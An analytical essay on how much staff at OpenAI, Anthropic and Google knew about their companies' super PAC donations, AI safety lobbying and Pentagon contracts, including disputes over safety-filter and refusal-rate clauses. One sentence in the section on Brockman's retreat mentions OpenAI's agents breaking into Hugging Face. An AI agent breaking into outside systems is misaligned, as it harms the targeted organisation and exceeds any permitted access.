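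Employees also donated directly to candidates. Many of these donations went to Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, and groups that favour AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him. Piper argued in June that the attacks had won Bores support, but he narrowly lost his primary that month.

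| Recipient | Donations from OpenAI employees | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC | more than $215,000 | Fearn |
| Dream NYC, a super PAC that backed Bores | $200,000, from Cerón Uribe | Fearn |
| Campaigns of Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel | about $220,000 | Fearn |

Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together also gave more than $2 million to Public First PAC, but does not say how much came from OpenAI's employees. All these sums are small compared with the $75.8 million that Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised by the end of June.

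The donations also came from fewer employees than the totals suggest. Cerón Uribe gave at least $428,000, about two-thirds of the money in the table. An earlier list that Transformer compiled from federal records names only 11 OpenAI employees who gave to Bores or Wiener, though ten of them had research or engineering jobs. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that Anthropic's staff and chief executive supported the same side. OpenAI's largest employee donors sided with Anthropic against OpenAI's president.

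Cerón Uribe explained his decision to WIRED. He had spent four years on strategies for reducing AI's harms to society, and had come to worry that the research would go to waste unless it led to rules that held companies accountable. If he was right, he couldn't tell whether his research was likely to achieve anything without knowing how his company and its leaders were trying to influence legislation.

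Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode, suggested to Fearn that the donations showed staff felt able to oppose their leaders openly. That is plausible for those who donated. However, NPR reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn have since alleged that it punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, which the company denies. The donations also provide no information about employees who objected but kept quiet.

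### Why the second gift never came

Lovely credited the employees with Brockman's retreat. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm's report *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026) attributed it to fear of losing talent to Anthropic. Guardrails Alliance, which is not a neutral source because it raises money by opposing the super PAC, said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed his mind. A representative of the Brockmans declined to comment to the New York Times.

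In February, Leading the Future told the Times that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, but it did not. So Brockman had missed the expected date before the May meeting, and two months before anyone on Slack warned of departures to Anthropic. The June thread therefore can't explain the initial delay, though it may have led him to decide against giving the money. Earlier complaints might have made him hesitate, or he might have been late for an unrelated reason.

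Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, put more weight on politics. The public had turned against AI and data centres, and more than 100 Democratic campaign staffers signed a letter urging their party to refuse the group's money. But Brockman wrote his message in June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and before the staffers' letter in September, so neither event can have influenced it. They may have discouraged him from changing his mind afterwards. The earlier backlash over the influencer campaign and the attacks on Bores is a more likely influence on the message.

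Brockman may also have had doubts of his own, regardless of any pressure from employees. He had criticised some of the group's spending before the June thread, and he told staff that he wanted to change its direction. Still, his message was about the effect on the company and its employees, and he sent it to them rather than to the public.

Staff pressure is therefore the most likely reason Brockman told employees he planned no further gift. The evidence that it also stopped the donations is weaker. It probably contributed, along with bad publicity and his own dissatisfaction, but nobody outside a small circle knows how much each factor mattered.

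### What staff did not know

The information gap here mostly took the third form, in which staff hear a position but not the actions behind it. OpenAI's leaders told employees that the company did not fund super PACs, and no public record contradicts this. But in the June 1 statement they left out Lehane's part in creating the group, which mattered to anyone judging how separate the group was from OpenAI. Employees could learn about his role from the Wall Street Journal and Wired, but not from the company's statement.

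Lovely argued in Obsolete that OpenAI's leaders keep the group at a distance partly so that employees won't feel responsible for what it does. On this view, the company benefits even if nobody in Washington believes the two are separate. Lovely is inferring this motive from public events, but it fits the fact that the statement seems to have reassured OpenAI's researchers more than it reassured people in Washington.

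If Kasten is right, congressional offices were mistaking the super PAC's requests for OpenAI's, and OpenAI may not have told its technical staff. The policy team deals with those offices and probably knew, but there is no evidence that it warned technical staff before outsiders did. This confusion matters to a safety researcher as much as the question of who paid, because lawmakers might discount OpenAI's support for a safety law if they believed its real position was the super PAC's.

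Staff also learned some things late. OpenAI published its fullest explanation more than nine months after the super PAC launched. Ten weeks after the second payment was due, Brockman told employees that he planned no further donations, though if he decided this only in June, he told them promptly.

The fourth form, in which the leaders don't know, may apply to the group's tactics. If OpenAI really didn't know about the group's operations, Lehane could not have told the May meeting about anonymous accounts that a vendor was running. But the company partly chose not to know. Brockman was one of the largest donors and could presumably have asked how the group was spending his money, and Lehane knew the people running it.

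Employees may soon have similar questions about the American Infrastructure Alliance, a new group that will work with local politicians on standards for data centres and try to prevent moratoriums on building them. Axios reported in late September that OpenAI was among its backers. This time the support comes from the company itself, so its leaders can't tell staff that it is personal.

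## Anthropic's private lobbying and what its staff could know

The dispute at Anthropic has been over what the company asked lawmakers to write into law, whereas OpenAI's staff mainly wanted to know who was behind a political campaign. Anthropic lobbied over a California bill in 2024 and circulated a federal discussion draft in 2026. Both times staff could read the company's published positions, but it did much of the work in private, and chief executive Dario Amodei did not describe some of that work until December 2026.

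### What Anthropic asked for on SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and answer to a new state office. The attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking the rules even if nobody had been hurt.

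In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. The company wanted to remove most of the enforcement that could take place before harm occurred and instead hold developers responsible for actual catastrophes, with courts considering the quality of the developer's safety plan. It also asked Wiener to remove the new office, narrow the protections for whistleblowers, and delete a rule requiring cloud providers to check the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of computing power.

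Wiener accepted several, but not all, of these changes in August. On August 21 Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The legislature passed it, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them for anything risky.

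Both of Anthropic's letters were public, so any employee could read them. Amodei described the work behind them in a long post on X on December 7, 2026. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) includes the full post in Chinese translation. He wrote that he spent many hours a day on the bill for several weeks while running a company of 500 people. He asked other AI companies about their objections, read the bill's more thoughtful critics and studied how regulation had worked in other industries.

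Anthropic also tried to soften the industry's opposition, and Amodei thinks it nearly succeeded. The other companies decided even the amended bill was too strict, and Anthropic was unwilling to concede more. Amodei wrote that one investor made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. Amodei also phoned the governor to repeat the company's position.

An employee who read both letters in 2024 would have known what Anthropic wanted changed and what it finally thought of the bill, but might not have known about the talks with rival companies or the investor's threats. Amodei may have told staff about them at the time, when the company was small, but no public record shows whether he did.

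### The employees' letter

On September 9, 2024, while Newsom was considering the bill, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, published a letter urging him to sign it. They warned that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They argued that companies could feasibly test for such dangers and take reasonable precautions against them.

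Current employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta who signed were contradicting their employers. Anthropic's signatories were closer to their employer's position, though they asked the governor to sign SB 1047 and did not hedge as Amodei had. All of them could take a position because the bill's text was public. A researcher who knew nothing about their company's lobbying could still compare the bill with what they knew about testing models.

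### Samin's allegations about the bill

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, alleges that the company lobbied hard to weaken SB 1047, tried to kill it, and did better than other AI companies only because of internal pressure. In an online essay that also suggests questions for staff to ask their leaders, he says Amazon significantly affected Anthropic's lobbying on the bill. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

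One participant in an online discussion called the first charge complicated and the next two false, saying that Anthropic's proposals would have turned a strong bill that could not become law into a weaker one that could. Another participant asked how Anthropic's leaders could be so confident of that, and why they couldn't still have said that the original bill was best. The answer was that politics at this level takes expertise and a lot of specific context. That may well be true, but most of Anthropic's engineers would have lacked that context too.

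The public record partly supports the charge that Anthropic watered down the bill. Anthropic asked for weaker enforcement and got some of what it asked for, and Amodei describes his aim as a compromise. Whether he was damaging the bill or trying to save it depends on whether the original could have become law. He thought it almost certainly couldn't, because every large AI company hated it and he expected a veto unless at least one of them became neutral.

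Newsom vetoed the bill despite the concessions, but the veto does not prove that the stronger version had no chance of becoming law. The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, and Newsom's stated objection was to which models the bill covered, an issue that Anthropic's main amendments did not address.

There is little evidence that Anthropic tried to defeat the bill. It could have joined the industry's opposition, as OpenAI did, but it told the governor that the bill would probably do more good than harm. The claim about Amazon is also weak. Amazon sells cloud computing, so it had an interest in removing the identity check on large customers, but lawmakers kept the check and Anthropic still cautiously backed the bill.

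The charge about internal pressure bears most directly on what staff knew, because employees can't object to lobbying they haven't heard about. No known public document or named witness supports the charge. The employees' letter can't have been the pressure Samin means, since it came 19 days after Amodei wrote to Newsom. Staff may have objected privately before then, though Amodei doesn't mention this in his December account.

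### Lobbying for stricter state laws

A company can also push for stricter regulation in private than its public record suggests. Critics have called SB 53, the AI transparency law that California passed in 2025, weak. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had earlier drafted a stronger version, which fed into the bill, and that the bill's author had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would be neutral. If so, an engineer who judged Anthropic by its support for SB 53 would have underestimated how much regulation it wanted. The earlier draft would be better evidence than Amodei's description of it.

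After SB 53 passed, Anthropic pushed for stricter bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, according to Amodei. He also believes the company played a key role in passing an Illinois law that he calls the strongest AI safety law in the country. He wrote that for every opinion piece he published in a major newspaper, he was doing many similar things in private that took just as much of his time.

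Outside reporting supports the part about Massachusetts. A state Senate proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic disagreed with other big technology companies over it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

### The leaked federal draft

In June 2026 Anthropic began advocating its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for regulating the most capable models. The company had previously concentrated on transparency laws, but the framework went further and called for mandatory tests and audits that could stop a model's release. Amodei says Anthropic was the first large AI company to support such requirements. Some congressional offices then asked to see the proposals in legislative form, and Amodei told his team to go ahead because he wanted to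 show that the company was serious and not just posturing in public.

The team last edited the resulting discussion draft on September 29, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). Politico published it on October 16. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Critics soon disputed three parts of the text.

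Under Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, the government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). A model that seemed likely to help someone poison 30 people would therefore have fallen below the threshold.

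Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the threshold came directly from California law and did not limit companies' liability. He also accepted that it was probably time to reconsider it. His defence is weaker than it looks, because the draft used the figures to determine when the government could stop a model, whereas SB 53, the California law, uses them to help define the catastrophic risks that a developer must plan for.

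To block a model, the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from any independent evaluator's findings. Hashim reported that the court would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The court would also have had to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

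Cimino defended the role of the courts in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse, but the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. He compared the procedure with urgent action on workplace safety and chemical risks. Mowshowitz objected that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He added that even under the workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer.

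In December, Amodei also wrote that agencies with a free hand to block models often follow no rigorous process and may approve more models than agencies that must justify their decisions to a court. That is a reasonable argument for making Commerce explain its decisions, but it doesn't justify requiring the court to weigh the downsides of blocking a model and not those of failing to block it.

The draft would have preempted state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI. Hashim lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws affected. If SB 315 is the Illinois law that Amodei takes some credit for, Anthropic's draft would have overridden one of the company's own successes. It would have left child safety and civil rights laws in place. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending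 a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore concluded that it would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are under existing law.

Critics mostly compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The bill would override much the same state laws, but it lacks the draft's ban on states suspending models. It also sets standards for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves and take payment from the companies they evaluate. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

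The draft also gave Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Only Congress could have tightened the rules later, even though Anthropic itself expects AI to advance very quickly.

Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI systems that automate AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also judged it stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

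### How the draft differed from the framework

Cimino said Anthropic has held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and then only narrowly. He called the right approach "scalpel-like". The framework supports common federal rules on disclosing tests and reporting incidents but leaves states an important role.

The draft's preemption of state rules on disclosure and incident reporting fits that description, but its limits on state rules for evaluators and on states' power to suspend a model are harder to reconcile with it. The spokesperson had told Politico that the bill represented the framework. Within days, Cimino called the wording "not precise enough" and promised that the company would bring it closer to the framework. He wanted to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's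 ability to shut a model down.

The draft also left out ideas that Amodei was promoting in public. He had recently published an essay about deliberately pacing AI development, and Cimino said the company was still working out whether those ideas could become law. An employee who had read the essay might easily have assumed Anthropic was already asking Congress for a slowdown.

### What Amodei knew about the draft

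In October, Amodei answered Calvin's criticisms on X and conceded for the first time that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. His December post was a reply to Bullock. According to 凤凰网, Bullock had written that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about AI safety legislation, but that it was time to judge the company by its actions.

In that reply, Amodei named two mistakes: the team should not have packaged the text to look like a complete bill, and the text's preemption provisions were too broad. He also admitted that he had not read the draft, and he took ultimate responsibility for the mistakes. EconoTimes reported his remark that the team had gone beyond its task, which on its own makes the episode sound more like a failure by subordinates than the full post does.

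In the same post, Amodei gave a much broader assurance that what Anthropic advocates in every setting exactly matches its published frameworks and blog posts. He can't have checked that this was true of the draft before it went to Congress, and he had just admitted that the draft was too broad on preemption. He may have meant that the company's aims were the same everywhere, even if the drafting was careless. But employees who relied on the assurance would have been wrong about what the draft sent to Congress would do.

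### Whether staff had seen it

There is no known public evidence of whether Anthropic's technical staff saw the draft before Politico published it, or of how they reacted internally. The policy team may have posted it on Slack for comment or shown it to nobody outside the team.

Two general accounts of the company establish nothing about the draft. Anthropic has grown to more than 5,000 employees, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to several former staff and people familiar with the company, it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes the company as "a massive organization with many silos and secrets", but Vendrov worked there in a junior role in 2022 and 2023 and says he has very little idea of what happens there now.

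Staff could find the company's proposals in public sources starting in June, and the bill text starting on October 16. Before the leak, an employee who wanted to compare the two would have needed a copy of the bill from a colleague or a contact in Congress.

### The limits of a promise to inform staff

Even if Anthropic had promised to tell employees everything its chief executive knew about its lobbying, they could still have believed that the company was asking for narrow preemption. A promise to brief them on major legislation might not have helped either, because Amodei did not consider the draft a major effort, so the company might have left it out of the briefings. But congressional offices had the text, and a lawmaker could have taken it, as Mowshowitz did, as a sign of what Anthropic would accept in a compromise.

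If Anthropic had promised to share every text it gave to lawmakers, staff would have seen the draft. Researchers who evaluate models might have noticed that the draft required no licence for evaluators, although a lawyer would be more likely to see why the words "without deference" mattered. Outside critics found the main problems within days of the leak, so an internal review could plausibly have caught some of them earlier.

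Even that promise would not have covered much of the work on SB 1047, which Amodei did in conversations with rival companies, the bill's sponsor and the governor. It might not cover the next round of lobbying either. Amodei has pledged that Anthropic will support mandatory audits, waiting periods to slow AI systems' improvement of their successors, and federal rules that serve mainly as a minimum for the states. But he is not sure the company will draft legislative language again, and suggests that members of Congress might instead write their own bills using an informal framework. Staff would then have less text to compare with the pledge, because Anthropic would make more of its requests in conversations they had not heard.

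## Government and military contracts

Anthropic's staff could read SB 1047 at any time, and the federal draft once it leaked. Employees of a company that works for the military may never see the contract, the document that matters most to them, because companies usually keep their contracts confidential. Classification can also keep uncleared staff from learning how the military uses the model, and the military doesn't have to tell the company unless the contract requires it.

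An employee can learn from a press release that a contract exists, but has to read the contract to learn what it permits, and sometimes needs the customer's records to learn how the customer uses the model.

It can be unclear whether a company even has a contract. After the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies on May 1, 2026, an official said some had active contracts while others were still waiting for formal ones, according to the Miami Herald. A company can also expand an existing contract without signing a new one. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reported that Google told Business Insider its April 2026 deal for classified work was an amendment to an existing contract.

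The terms are hard to guess because many of these deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main rulebook for federal contracts. According to Lawfare, the only safeguards in such an agreement are those the two sides negotiate. An engineer therefore can't assume that the usual clauses apply.

### Project Maven in 2018

In 2017, Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Many employees first heard of it in early 2018, when colleagues discussed it on an internal mailing list, and Gizmodo soon reported it. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. She put the contract's value at $9 million, but emails that later leaked put it at $15 million or more.

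Greene's assurance covered only what Google was building. Employees argued in a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that the military could easily use the technology for such tasks once it had it. They asked Pichai to cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. About 4,000 people signed the letter, and several resigned.

Google decided not to renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Defence officials criticised Google for refusing to support US national security while continuing to work in China, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026).

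Google has since become less accommodating of staff objections. In 2024 it fired more than two dozen employees after protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Israel, according to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Staff had learned about Maven from a mailing list, so the closures removed one way they might have heard about later contracts.

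### The 2025 awards and Anthropic's dispute

The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO (2025), announced Anthropic's July 2025 award together with awards to Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI, each with the same maximum value. Staff therefore knew from the start that the contracts existed. The public got its first detailed look at the terms 14 months later, when a freedom of information lawsuit produced more than 400 heavily redacted pages, which The Intercept described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

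The companies had agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", brief the Pentagon on their models, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of future AI systems. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. Safety researchers often forecast the risks of future AI systems in their ordinary work, so some of them may have been producing material that their company owed the Pentagon. It is not known whether they were aware of this.

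Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the companies' later "red lines" (the uses they say they will not allow) because the work included "autonomous systems". That phrase could also cover unarmed vehicles and software, so it doesn't prove that any company agreed to build autonomous weapons. But an employee who had read only the 2025 announcements would not have known to ask whether the work included them.

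In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted an AI strategy that required contracts to allow "any lawful use", according to *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary. Anthropic wanted exceptions for surveillance of US citizens and for lethal strikes without human involvement. It had also reportedly raised concerns about the use of its model, Claude, in the January raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Gioino 2026, *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei's principled stand*).

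The Pentagon gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the talks, said the department had offered concessions. Amodei publicly refused the day before the deadline. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant to keep its products out of military work.

A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected officials are accountable to voters, Congress and the courts for lawful military decisions, while a supplier that can veto those decisions is not. But a promise to obey the law would not rule out some practices that most people would call mass surveillance. Legal experts told Fortune that agencies may legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI.

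Courts have also disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in northern California called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld it, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

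Anthropic's staff could follow their company's position closely because Amodei argued for it in public, but there is no public evidence that technical staff had read the contract itself. Published accounts differ on what Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating. The Intercept describes a follow-up deal to put Claude on classified networks. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in a July letter to Hegseth, described an attempt to remove limits that the Pentagon had already accepted. Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, also wrote that Anthropic was content to continue under its existing contract. An employee who had not read the contract could not tell whether the company was defending old terms or asking for new ones.

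### What OpenAI and Google told their staff

In the week of the deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter urging their executives to "continue to refuse" Pentagon demands to use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. The word "continue" suggests that the signatories believed both companies had so far refused.

OpenAI reached its own agreement on February 27 and published a long explanation the next day. The company said it had kept Anthropic's two red lines and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI published the details and answered questions on X under pressure from a public backlash. It is unclear how much of the wording OpenAI's staff had seen before the company signed.

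Sam Altman called the deal "definitely rushed" and later apologised, calling it "sloppy and opportunistic". Employees objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. On March 2 OpenAI announced new wording on surveillance, the change Altman discussed in the leaked memo. The protests probably hastened the change, but staff and customers were complaining at the same time, so it is hard to say which group had more influence.

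Google told its staff much less. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), by Alex Turner, gives the fullest account. Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. In February he read press reports that Google was close to a deal and posted about them in an internal discussion channel, where more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He then gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

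Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight procedures. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, passed it to senior policy staff. Turner wrote in Transformer that relatively junior staff reviewed it but the senior staff never replied. He says senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign. A DeepMind researcher, who may have been Turner, told Transformer the same thing.

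In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, though not on Google's behalf. Employees might still reasonably have taken this as a hint about where the company was heading.

On April 27 more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. Quartz (2026) reported that they worried such work would keep them from knowing how the military used their technology. Like Turner, they relied on press reports of the negotiations. Google signed the deal the same day.

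Staff found out about the deal from news stories shared in group chats. Turner heard at 11:45 pm from a Signal group chat. The nearest thing to an announcement was a note in that day's internal newsletter from Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs. Walker wrote that the company supported "the consensus that has emerged" about lawful use of AI, but did not mention a deal.

A later internal memo said that Google "proudly" works with the US military. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Fortune that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement either, and that many employees were still unaware of the deal a week after Google signed it. By then the Pentagon had named Google in its May 1 announcement, so employees could get official confirmation more easily from the Pentagon than from Google.

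Turner warns that readers can't verify his characterisations, and he left the company in protest. But Transformer's reporting and the researcher who spoke to Fortune support his claim that Google did not announce the deal internally. Google did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. It may have had legal or commercial reasons to say nothing during negotiations, but those reasons were much weaker once the Pentagon had published Google's name.

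### What the agreements permit

OpenAI published some of its contract, and The Information obtained wording from Google's. In both cases, the text is weaker than a flat ban.

| Subject | OpenAI's stated red line | OpenAI's published clause | Google's reported clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | Not to be "intentionally used" to surveil US persons, consistent with applicable laws | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
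| Autonomous weapons | No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | "Should not be used for" these weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| Safety filters | OpenAI keeps full control | None published | Google must adjust filters at the government's request |

The surveillance clause OpenAI first published banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for monitoring under some constraint. The March addition is broader and covers data bought from commercial brokers, but it still applies only to intentional or deliberate surveillance. Warren asked Hegseth whether the eight companies' agreements allow incidental surveillance, in which an agency collects Americans' data while looking for something else.

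OpenAI's weapons clause forbids a use only where a law or Pentagon policy requires human control. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company gives two answers to this problem. It says that it provides its models only through the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. It also says that the contract holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing. Among the published clauses, only the one citing the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons clearly refers to a dated version of a policy. The unpublished parts may tie the other rules to a date.

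Google's terms seem weaker. Charlie Bullock of LawAI argued that the phrase "should not" places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The agreement also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. On Bullock's reading, Google would have to remove a technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He added that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so other clauses could undermine the published ones.

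A contract document released to The Intercept included a request that OpenAI provide a model with "minimal refusal rates". This clause would matter especially to safety researchers, who train models to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI said that the document was an early draft and that it had rejected this language. The Pentagon also denied that the clause was in the final agreement (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*).

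Some evidence casts doubt on OpenAI's denial. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the clause was in the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A separate document shows that OpenAI agreed on February 6 to a version of the contract with the same number. But agencies sometimes release the wrong file, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough to be embarrassing if it is false. OpenAI could settle the matter for its own researchers by showing them the signed page.

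### Resignations and Google's reply

Others besides Turner also left Google. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts. Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. Dean left during the summer to found a startup, but there is no public evidence that the Pentagon deal was the reason.

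Liguori joined in 2023 to work on using AI to route electricity through the grid more efficiently. She stopped working when news of the April deal came out, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned six months later, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Her situation differed from that of engineers assigned to Maven in 2018, who could decline to work on that one programme. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the 2026 protests concerned Google's AI as a whole, including the Gemini models. Someone who improves a general-purpose model contributes to every use of it, including uses they can't find out about.

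Google told the BBC that it checks public-sector contracts against its AI principles and usage policies, and that employees have channels for raising concerns, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Kirsch told the BBC that this oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for military and classified work. Staff outside the review have little basis for deciding who is right. Turner got his proposal to the chief executive, so some channel existed, but he says he received no answer.

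Few people have resigned, given Google's size. Those who did had careers that made resigning easier, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues share their views.

### How the military uses the models

On February 28, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. US Central Command was using Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that used Claude and other AI tools to generate targets and rank them by importance. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Palantir, one of the contractors that took up the Maven work after Google withdrew, built the platform.

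In June a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei about the strike on the school. He called it terrible and said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We don't know exactly how these models were used." He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

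The Next Web objected that Amodei could not know the principle had been followed if he didn't know how the model had been used. He may have meant that military procedure requires a person to approve each strike. That would fairly describe the rule, but it is not evidence of what happened in Minab. Even if an officer approved the strike, Amodei's answer does not establish how much time the officer had or whether anyone checked the target.

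Amodei could have read Anthropic's draft bill but chose to leave it to his team. He did not know what role Anthropic's model had played in Minab, and he could not simply look it up. The model was running on another company's platform for a military customer during a war, and Palantir or the Pentagon probably held any records of its role. Employees therefore could not have learned about that role from a staff meeting or internal memo.

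The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether the Pentagon has enough data about companies' proprietary systems to monitor how well those systems work. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee backed limiting Hegseth's travel funds until he released the investigation into the strike, according to Amnesty International USA.

OpenAI says it will be able to check that the Pentagon respects the company's red lines. It runs its own safety software in the cloud, including classifiers that flag particular kinds of request or answer. It also has engineers with security clearances working alongside the military, and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The February contract allows the engineers to work in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations.

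If this works as described, a few OpenAI employees will know far more than Amodei did. But a classifier can't show what an officer did with the model's answer after reading it. The cleared employees also can't tell their colleagues what they see, so most of OpenAI's safety researchers would depend on a colleague's assurance that nothing was wrong, without being able to ask what the colleague had checked.

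The released contract has a section called "System Oversight", which might explain what OpenAI can check, but the government redacted all of it. The Google and xAI documents contain no such section. Those companies may still have oversight rights under their contracts covering classified networks, which The Intercept is still waiting to receive.

### What companies could disclose

A company can disclose much about a classified contract without revealing classified facts, most easily which uses the contract permits and prohibits. OpenAI published clauses on both types of use the day after it reached its agreement, and the Pentagon announced that the May agreements covered "lawful operational use". Neither disclosure identified a mission, a target or a military unit. In her letter, Warren asks for the exact language of all eight agreements, in unclassified form as far as practicable.

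A company could also tell staff which office approves exceptions and what rules it follows, without describing any request. For example, if an official asks Google to loosen a safety filter, someone at Google has to decide whether the contract requires it. Turner's proposal, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, would give this decision to a review body with seven seats, two of them for the cloud business, and limit delays to ten days. Other employees would know who made a decision but not the reasons for it, because the deliberations would be kept under attorney-client privilege.

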